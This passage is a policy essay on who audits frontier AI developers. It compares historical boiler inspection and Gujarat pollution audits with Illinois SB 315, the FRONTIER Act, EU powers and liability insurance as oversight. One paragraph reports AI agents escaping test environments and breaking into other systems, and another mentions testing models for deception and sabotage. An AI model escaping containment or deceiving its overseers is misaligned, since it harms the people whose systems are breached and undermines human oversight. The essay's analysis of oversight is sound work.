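Auditing in Gujarat was so bad that both the auditors and the plants admitted it was unreliable, so the same reforms would probably achieve less in industries where inspectors already do their jobs. Money raised for the study also paid for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether plants would agree to fund one themselves. A pool for AI auditors would need a permanent source of money.

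### When client-paid inspectors stay accurate

Much of the inspection that clients pay for seems honest. The Hartford company's inspectors reported thousands of dangerous defects a year to the owners who paid for their visits, and Germany, where members funded the associations, had a low explosion rate. These results would be hard to explain if payment by the client always corrupted inspection.

Boiler owners often wanted to know about defects, because an explosion would destroy their own property. A factory in Gujarat knew it was polluting and gained nothing from a report that proved it, since most of the damage fell on other people. Payment by the client is therefore most dangerous when the client wants the certificate but not the information. But even a client that stands to lose a lot can underestimate a risk or put off an expensive repair. Vale, for example, had strong financial reasons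 to prevent the collapse for which it later agreed to pay billions.

Having many small clients also helps, because an inspector can afford to lose one, as the Manchester association could. In Gujarat an audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, so a single plant could make up 7 percent or more of its work. But having many clients is not enough if they all want leniency, because an inspector who is strict with one may lose the others too. The members of a Prussian association had reason to want strict inspections, because they could all lose their exemption if inspections were lax.

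The threat of losing a licence can help keep an inspector strict, but only if someone finds out when the inspector is wrong. Before the experiment, Gujarat had most of the usual safeguards on paper. Auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, so dishonest auditors had little to fear.

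Re-inspecting plants at random makes that threat more credible without repeating every inspection. If each plant has a one-in-five chance of being re-inspected, an auditor who falsifies reports at ten plants faces about an 89 percent chance that at least one of them will be re-inspected (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

A single back-check may not prove much, however, because pollution changes from day to day and an honest auditor's reading can differ from one taken ten days later. The Gujarat researchers dealt with this by averaging the differences over many readings. Boilers would have been easier to back-check, because a plate that has rusted thin will be just as thin when the second inspector arrives.

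## Who evaluates frontier AI, who pays and who can refuse, 2023 to December 2026

Frontier AI developers have more use for an honest audit than Gujarat's factories did, because they often don't know everything a new model can do. But an unwelcome finding can delay a release, and much of the harm from a model that helps with a cyberattack or a weapon would fall on people who never used it. As of December 2026, developers in the United States can still refuse to let outsiders examine their models. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further.

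### Testing by invitation

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute to test advanced AI. These are now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private evaluators include METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. Some commercial firms sell evaluations too.

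At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. They sent a model questions and read its answers. A few saw models before release. The government institutes could sometimes also read internal documents and the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers. Very few outsiders could examine the calculations inside a model.

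Developers also control most of the other terms. They usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, and they can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release tests, but some developers' reports on new models mention outside evaluators without naming them. Marten similarly complained that the boiler associations' reports left out where an explosion had happened.

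Some evaluators depend on developers for money, and nearly all depend on them for access, so even an evaluator that takes no fee can lose its work if it displeases a developer. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, bars payment that depends on the result and leaves the choice of methods to the evaluator. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under these rules, a developer that dislikes a result could still hire a different evaluator next time.

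Voluntary tests have had some effect. AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work, and outside reviewers checked OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems. A competitor has the expertise and a commercial reason to look for faults, but it may be lenient if it expects leniency in return.

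These are mostly cases that the developers were willing to make public, so they can't show how often a developer ignored a finding or turned an evaluator away. The tests are also usually done only once, and developers often update a system without letting outsiders retest it.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose a much deeper examination. Auditors would check a developer's claims and practices on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

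To see whether the list was complete, they compared it with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI. This is a reasonable check for familiar kinds of harm but a weak one for catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer may carefully restrict its public model while running internal versions with fewer limits. The same model can behave differently after staff connect it to a new tool or loosen a filter. A company can also guard its public service well but poorly protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could run the stolen model without the safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

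Auditors would therefore study together the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. They would examine the hardware partly because records of its use could reveal a large training run the company had not disclosed. A boiler inspector could count the boilers by walking around the works, but an AI auditor might have to infer from computing records that a model exists.

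The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs |
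| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors mostly take the developer's word for anything they can't test directly, which is a little like examining a boiler only from the outside. At level 2, they would repeat a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 would be practical by about the middle of 2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

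Developers have legitimate secrets, so the proposal borrows methods from company mergers and computer security. Auditors might read sensitive papers only on the company's premises, or a small team might see material that it could not share with colleagues. Anthropic and AISI have tested secure hardware that protects each side's material from the other, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

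If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors should assume that the missing information is unfavourable, as financial auditors sometimes do. A favourable conclusion would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed enough to undermine it. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report, but the auditors would keep a record of its objections. The company's board would see the full report, and the public would see a shortened one.

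### Which tests governments should do

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, and that it is safer not to concentrate all AI oversight in one institution.

The case for public testers is strongest where the test itself is dangerous. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs hard questions and correct answers, and some of those answers could help a weapon-maker. Governments already have such knowledge and employ people with clearance to see it. Giving it to several competing firms would create more places where it could leak. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, since they think level 4 audits would probably need government involvement to get access to national security information.

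A developer also can't replace a government institute with a cheaper or friendlier one. But public testers can have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants a powerful model for its armed forces may not be eager to find fault with it, and France's salaried mining engineers often blamed workers for explosions that the engineers' own inspections should have prevented. Public status doesn't give a tester access to models either. AISI and CAISI have been testing them by agreement with the developers.

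American policy may be moving towards a larger public role. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, President Trump signed an executive order in the summer of 2026 that signalled more oversight of the most powerful models, at least where they affect national security. A sensible division would leave weapons tests to public bodies and give private auditors the slower work of checking a company's security and decisions. Some proposals based on nuclear regulation divide the work similarly.

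### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act broadly follows the laws of California and New York, but that only Illinois requires an independent audit. The act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

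Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

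The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the developer decides whether a model is too risky to release, but the law doesn't set the limits. A developer with weak rules could therefore pass by following them. France's yearly boiler visits had a similar weakness, because the engineers mostly checked that the required devices were present.

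The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI has no generally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for auditing. Unless someone writes one before 2028, auditors will be in the same position as the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who had to certify that boilers were "sound" without a definition of the word.

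A bad report does not stop a developer from deploying a model. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state. If the report shows that the developer broke its own framework, the attorney general, who alone can sue under the Act, can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

The same penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit. A thorough audit, at level 2, would cost $1 million or more, which might exceed the maximum penalty for a first violation. Most large companies would probably still comply, because openly refusing would look bad to customers and investors. But the penalty gives them little reason to buy a better audit than the law requires.

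### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). IAPP says an earlier draft adopted Illinois's idea of independent audits and greatly expanded it.

One of the two outside checks in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. It applies to developers that over three years have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A well-funded company with little revenue could fall under this rule but not under the Illinois law.

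The other check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by a new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. This would close the gap in the Illinois law that lets a company pass by following a weak framework.

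The IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any faults, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If the IVO concluded that new information made an earlier favourable report wrong, it would have to send a correction within seven days.

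Cost is unlikely to be a serious objection for these companies. Two level 2 audits a year might cost $2 million, which would add about 0.06 percent to the average annual spending of a company that has spent $10 billion over three years. Developers are more likely to worry about delays and outsiders learning their secrets.

Under the bill, a model is safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's usefulness as well as its danger, and a very useful model could pass with a higher risk. Each IVO would propose its own methods and benchmarks when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary would have to approve them and would set minimum requirements, but developers might still be able to choose between stricter and looser methods. American boilermakers, by contrast, had one engineering code that every inspector could cite.

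A failed assessment would not usually stop a model either. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaching duties such as hiring an IVO, giving it access and reporting back. It sets no penalty for declining a change the IVO recommends, though the Under Secretary's rules might add one.

The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk, which an IVO would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day.

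The IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. The insurer at Redcar could have used the same defence, because its engineers had warned the owners that the boilers were unsafe. The owners were free to ignore that warning, but under this bill the government would also receive it.

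The IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. The French women who sued TÜV Rheinland over its careless inspections would probably have lost under such a rule. Without immunity, a small evaluator might refuse work that exposed it to billions of dollars in claims. But the rule would leave the loss of its licence as the main penalty an evaluator faced for careless work.

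The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. This could become a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models more cheaply. Lindsey raised this objection to the $100 million threshold in California's S.B. 1047. The duty to hire an IVO would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for clients. If writing the rules took the full 180 days allowed, the duty would begin no earlier than about a year and a half after the bill became law.

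In September, LegiScan's bill tracker listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that even those 11 bills had not reached the House floor. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the act if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker than the main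 bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause overriding state laws because the wording was not precise enough.

### Optional certificates and European powers

Other American schemes reward developers for getting certified instead of requiring certification. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes two. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut enacted a pilot under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). A certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

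Such a scheme has the same weakness as voluntary boiler inspection, because the companies that most need checking can stay away. Protection from liability might attract some of them, but Weil objects that a company no longer liable for the harm it causes has little reason to do more than earn the certificate.

The European Union relies on a public authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

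The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU law exempts research and so does not cover such tests. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act avoid part of this problem by explicitly covering models that a developer uses only internally.

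| Law or bill | Latest status | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Publication, and a possible fine |
| FRONTIER Act (IVO assessments) | Pending in a House committee, September 2026 | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Report to the government, and suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
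| Connecticut pilot | Law | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Developer | No certificate to use in court |
| California SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Developer, from accredited bodies | Developer | No protection from lawsuits |
| EU AI Act | Powers in force since August 2026 | Commission | Commission | Limits on sale, and fines |

### Manchester and Prussia

Voluntary AI testing resembles the Manchester association's inspections. In both, the client invites the inspector and can refuse the visit or ignore the advice.

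The Manchester association was also meant to keep the government out, as Fairbairn openly said. It is harder to show that AI developers have the same motive. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's mandatory reviews. But the Manchester association's members also came to support compulsory inspection once the alternative was a bill for government inspectors. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws such as Illinois's and let developers choose their own verifiers. A company could support it because it wanted more safety, or because it wanted one familiar set of rules instead of many.

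Licensed IVOs would be closer to the German associations after 1872. In both systems the state recognises private bodies, receives regular reports from them and can withdraw its recognition. The American government would have better information than Prussia, which had only the associations' own lists of boilers and results, because it could read the full reports and order an extra assessment to check them.

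But a Prussian boiler owner who left an association came back under a state inspector. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer unhappy with one IVO could hire another, and the Act provides no public inspector to take over.

### A handful of clients

The Manchester association had hundreds of members and could withstand losing one. An AI auditor would have far fewer clients. Brundage and colleagues report that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. An auditor would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within the 10 percent limit, or seven to stay within 15 percent.

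If only five developers were big enough to need an IVO, even an auditor that worked for all five would get 20 percent of its income from each. If five IVOs shared the work equally, each would have one client. In such a small market, adding competitors makes every auditor more dependent on each client. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could also reduce its dependence by working for smaller AI companies or in other industries, as the TÜV companies do.

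The members of a Prussian association had reason to want one another inspected strictly because they shared an exemption, but AI developers would have no shared exemption to protect. If one IVO lost its licence, its clients would move to another and their competitors would lose nothing. A serious accident could still hurt all developers by turning the public against AI, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, but this is a much weaker reason to care how strict a rival's auditor is.

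Frontier AI developers are easier to cover because there are so few of them. In 1870 private inspectors reached fewer than one in five British boilers, and thousands of small owners were hard even to find. A law that applies to five companies could cover much of the most advanced AI, but it would miss developers who stay below its thresholds or outside the country's jurisdiction.

### Access and staff

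A boiler owner could refuse to stop work for an internal examination, but an inspector who got inside could see the rust and needed little help to understand it. An AI auditor may need the developer's computers to run the tests and its engineers to explain the results. The developer also decides which version of the model the auditor sees. A legal right of access, as in Illinois, solves part of this problem, but it doesn't ensure that staff will help, and an auditor may not know which records to ask for.

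Auditors would also come from the same small pool of people as the developers' own staff. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in a frontier company, and those who have left a private one may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left the company could do narrow technical work but not lead the audit.

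Patrick Shields, the inspector who died at Rochester, was an experienced boilermaker, so he too had worked in the trade he inspected. But a former boilermaker could inspect boilers at many firms that had never employed him, while a former AI researcher may have to audit an old employer or a company where he hopes to work next. The Hartford company also barred its inspectors from having a financial interest in boilers, which was easy to follow when few of them had been paid in shares of boiler companies.

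### Can licensing and competition keep auditors honest?

Supporters of IVOs know that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, but they answer that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence and that competition will reward verifiers who find better methods. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that wrote model legislation for IVOs, praised the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of independent verifiers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, which she calls "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball compares his version to bank supervision.

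Weil expects competition to push verifiers towards leniency, as it pushed credit rating agencies when banks shopped for favourable ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also thinks the argument for licensing IVOs undermines itself, because it assumes governments lack the AI expertise they would need to tell a good IVO from a bad one. He would instead make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking.

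His first objection is strong where the developer chooses the verifier. The disagreement at Redcar over whether an insurer had held back for fear of losing a customer shows how hard such leniency is to prove afterwards. American boiler insurers also competed, and there is no sign that their inspections collapsed, but their customers stood to lose their own factories. Similarly, Weil thinks Underwriters Laboratories can test electrical goods at the manufacturers' expense because the people who could get hurt are mostly the buyers. A company that buys an AI service has less reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

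The objection to licensing seems overstated, because a government can catch a bad verifier without matching every verifier's expertise. Random re-inspection was one of the changes that together made Gujarat's auditors far more accurate. Five developers with two reports each would produce ten reports a year, so repeating one in five would mean two extra assessments. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce earlier findings, and AISI or CAISI staff could presumably help judge a disagreement.

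Repeating an AI assessment would be harder than repeating a smoke measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment as a still unsolved technical and policy problem, so two honest verifiers might well disagree. Weil is right that the government would need some people who could tell an honest disagreement from a careless report, but it would need far fewer than if it did all the assessments itself.

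The simplest remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their verifiers. The Under Secretary could assign licensed IVOs at random and pay them from a levy on developers, and the IVOs could still compete for licences and develop better methods. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and they wanted progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a share of the state's cost of running its law, and it could collect such a levy the same way. But the law doesn't use the money to pay auditors, and it leaves each developer to find its own auditor.

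## Insurers as inspectors of AI developers

Developers could keep choosing their own inspectors if inspectors lost money by being lenient. In July 2026, Weil proposed such an arrangement, which would require frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance and leave the checking to their insurers. Among current proposals, his is closest to what the boiler insurers did in Manchester and Hartford.

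### Weil's proposal

Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers were solvent. Insurers would judge whether a model was safe, so the government would not have to. An insurer could use its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator, who would answer to a company with money at risk. The insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much. It could also require the developer to fix any faults it found as a condition of continued cover.

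With few past losses to go on, insurers would base the premium on what they could observe, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer had deployed the model. They would charge more for a model that was hard to assess, so a developer could lower its premium by letting inspectors see more.

Weil draws on two older institutions. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment that could burn down the buildings they insured. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to insurers. His other example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians, like victims of an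 AI-assisted cyberattack, have no say in choosing the product that harms them.

In both cases, insurers as a group backed one tester. A carmaker that dislikes its crash-test rating can't switch to a more lenient institute. Under Weil's plan, each developer would choose among competing insurers, as the owner at Redcar could. The insurer there was lenient even with its own money at risk, but it stood to lose only about £45 on each boiler, so a larger policy might have made it stricter.

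An AI policy would have to be large for inspection to pay for itself. Suppose a level 2 audit costs $1 million and halves the yearly chance of a full claim, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The audit then saves the insurer, on average, 0.5 percent of the sum insured, so it is worth buying only if the policy is for more than $200 million. A continuous examination that cost $5 million a year and reduced the risk by the same amount would break even at $1 billion. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. A large compulsory policy could therefore give an AI insurer a reason to inspect that many boiler insurers lacked, but a low legal minimum would give it as little reason to inspect as a £100 boiler policy gave.

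Compulsory cover would also give insurers more power. A British boiler insurer could refuse to renew a policy but could not stop the owner from using the boiler. If the law barred developers from operating without insurance, a developer that every insurer refused to cover would have to stop. Weil accepts this and thinks the system is working if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium.

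Weil also concedes that an insurer can lose no more than its capital. In an extreme catastrophe, the insurer would itself be unable to pay the full damages, and would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, 800 times as much, and Weil thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost that or more.

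### What insurers cover in late 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they did not exclude them, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the wording most American general liability insurers start from, introduced optional clauses for generative AI. One excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" a model that creates text, images, audio, video or code.

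Not all insurers have adopted such clauses. Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, according to Trout, so a policy that does not mention AI often covers AI-related losses, though the customer may have to sue to get that cover. For catastrophes, however, Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

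Some insurers deliberately sell AI cover. Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies that cover losses from chatbot errors.

The Hartford company, which now trades as HSB and belongs to Munich Re, also announced liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI in March 2026 (HSB, 2026). In one of its examples, an AI-controlled air-conditioning system leaves water on the floor and someone slips. In another, a shop's employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the customer's home floods. HSB sells the cover through other insurers, which add it to their own policies, subject to regulators' approval. The announcement does not mention any inspection of the customer's AI tools, whereas in the 1860s the company sold mostly inspection, with a little insurance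 attached.

A few start-ups are trying to bring inspection back. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, says in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that it is developing technical standards, audits and risk models for insurers. Much of the demand for such services comes from businesses that want some assurance before buying AI products from young companies.

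Frontier developers have little insurance relative to the claims they could face. In 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person said the figure was much lower. EconoFact adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That loss arose from a dispute with authors, so a safety inspector could hardly have prevented it.

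In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

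Anthropic's finances weaken the argument that insurance should be compulsory because insurers can pay damages that developers can't. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, but that Anthropic might survive one by raising more money. By October 2026 Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, but it could probably still pay any loss that private insurers would cover.

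For a developer that rich, an insurer would mainly contribute a second opinion on the risk, which is Trout's main argument for insurance. He thinks developers take too little care because they are racing for market share, young companies are overconfident, and competitors benefit from safety research without paying for it. An insurer does not face most of these pressures, although it must compete for customers.

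### Too few developers to pool

An insurer can promise to pay large losses out of small premiums because the losses of many customers roughly average out. Suppose n customers each have the same chance p of making a claim in a given year, all for the same amount, and that one customer's claim doesn't affect another's. The insurer should expect np claims a year, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the expected number gives the relative spread of total claims:

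spread = √((1 − p)/(np))

If an insurer covers 20,000 boilers and each has a 0.05 percent chance of exploding in a given year, it expects 10 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 times that number. Most years bring between 7 and 13 claims. Setting aside enough money each year for 20 claims would cover the losses in more than 99 years out of 100.

Suppose an insurer covers five AI developers, each with a 1 percent chance of a major claim in any year. This figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. The spread is about 4.5. In 95 years out of 100 there would be no claim. If each policy were for $1 billion and the insurer charged only enough to cover expected losses, it would collect $50 million a year. A single claim would use up 20 years of premiums, and it could come in the first year. The insurer would need about 1,000 such developers to bring the spread down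 to 0.3.

This assumes that losses are independent. If they tend to occur together, the spread is larger by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two customers' claims. This correlation is 0 if the claims are independent and 1 if they always occur together.

| Illustration | Customers | Yearly chance of a claim | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 20,000 | 0.05% | 0 | 0.3 |
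| AI developers, independent losses | 5 | 1% | 0 | 4.5 |
| AI developers, always hit together | 5 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Businesses using the same AI model | 20,000 | 0.05% | 0.01 | 4.5 |

The last row matters for insurers such as HSB, which cover businesses that use AI. A correlation of only 0.01 makes 20,000 customers as hard to insure as five independent developers. At that correlation, when one business makes a claim, the chance that any other given business makes one rises from 0.05 percent to about 1 percent.

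An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But they worry about the failure of one widely used model leading to thousands of claims at once, which they cannot price. Boilers seldom failed together, although eleven did at Redcar.

Trout accepts that pooling risk works badly for catastrophes, but argues that this is why insurers would make good inspectors of AI. An insurer that can't rely on averages has to study how losses happen and make its customers prevent them.

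This is plausible once an insurer has committed to covering a risk, but insurers usually respond to a new catastrophic risk by leaving the market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited their cover. A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would not by itself make insurers willing to sell it.

Developers might then use captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive could satisfy the law without putting any outsider's money at risk, and its inspectors would work for the company they inspected. Trout would therefore not let captives meet the requirement.

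### Whose loss, and from what cause

Early boiler policies mainly covered the owner's boiler and buildings, whereas an AI liability policy would pay only when the developer was legally responsible for harm to someone else. The insurer could then save money either by preventing accidents or by hiring lawyers to defeat claims. Trout calls the second option the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. Lawyers were less useful to a boiler insurer, because a wrecked boiler house cost the same to rebuild whoever was to blame.

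The Manchester association had feared that insurance would make owners careless, but a boiler owner usually lost more than the insurer paid. Weil would give developers a similar reason to be careful by making them bear part of each loss.

Investigators could often tell from the pieces why a boiler had burst, but the cause of an AI-related harm may be much harder to prove. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that their chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). A court hearing such a case may have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life. After a cyberattack that used an AI model, the attacker, the model's developer and a victim with poor security might share the blame.

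Some harms could also take years to appear. Workers inhaled asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to prevent the exposure. Trout proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence, as nuclear operators are. That would leave less to dispute in court, but victims would still have to show that the developer's model had caused the harm.

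### Did cyber insurers make their clients safer?

Cyber insurance is a useful test because its insurers also faced changing technology, poor data and attacks that could hit many clients at once. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff cite its record to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to make AI safer. An essay published by the Institute for Law & AI makes the same case and calls cyber insurers' efforts "largely ineffective" at reducing their clients' overall exposure.

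One reason is that insurers asked little of their clients. A study Schneier quotes in *On Cybersecurity Insurance* found that they rarely wrote basic security procedures into contracts and that their discounts gave clients only a marginal incentive to improve. They did pay for help after an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) still found that most policies encouraged clients to manage the consequences of a breach more than to prevent one.

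Insurers have sometimes made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers now run much of the response to a breach, largely because they can keep the findings confidential in a later lawsuit. Trout adds that lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the client.

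Insurers' record has improved. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, standard. According to Trout, insurers have also begun to scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire.

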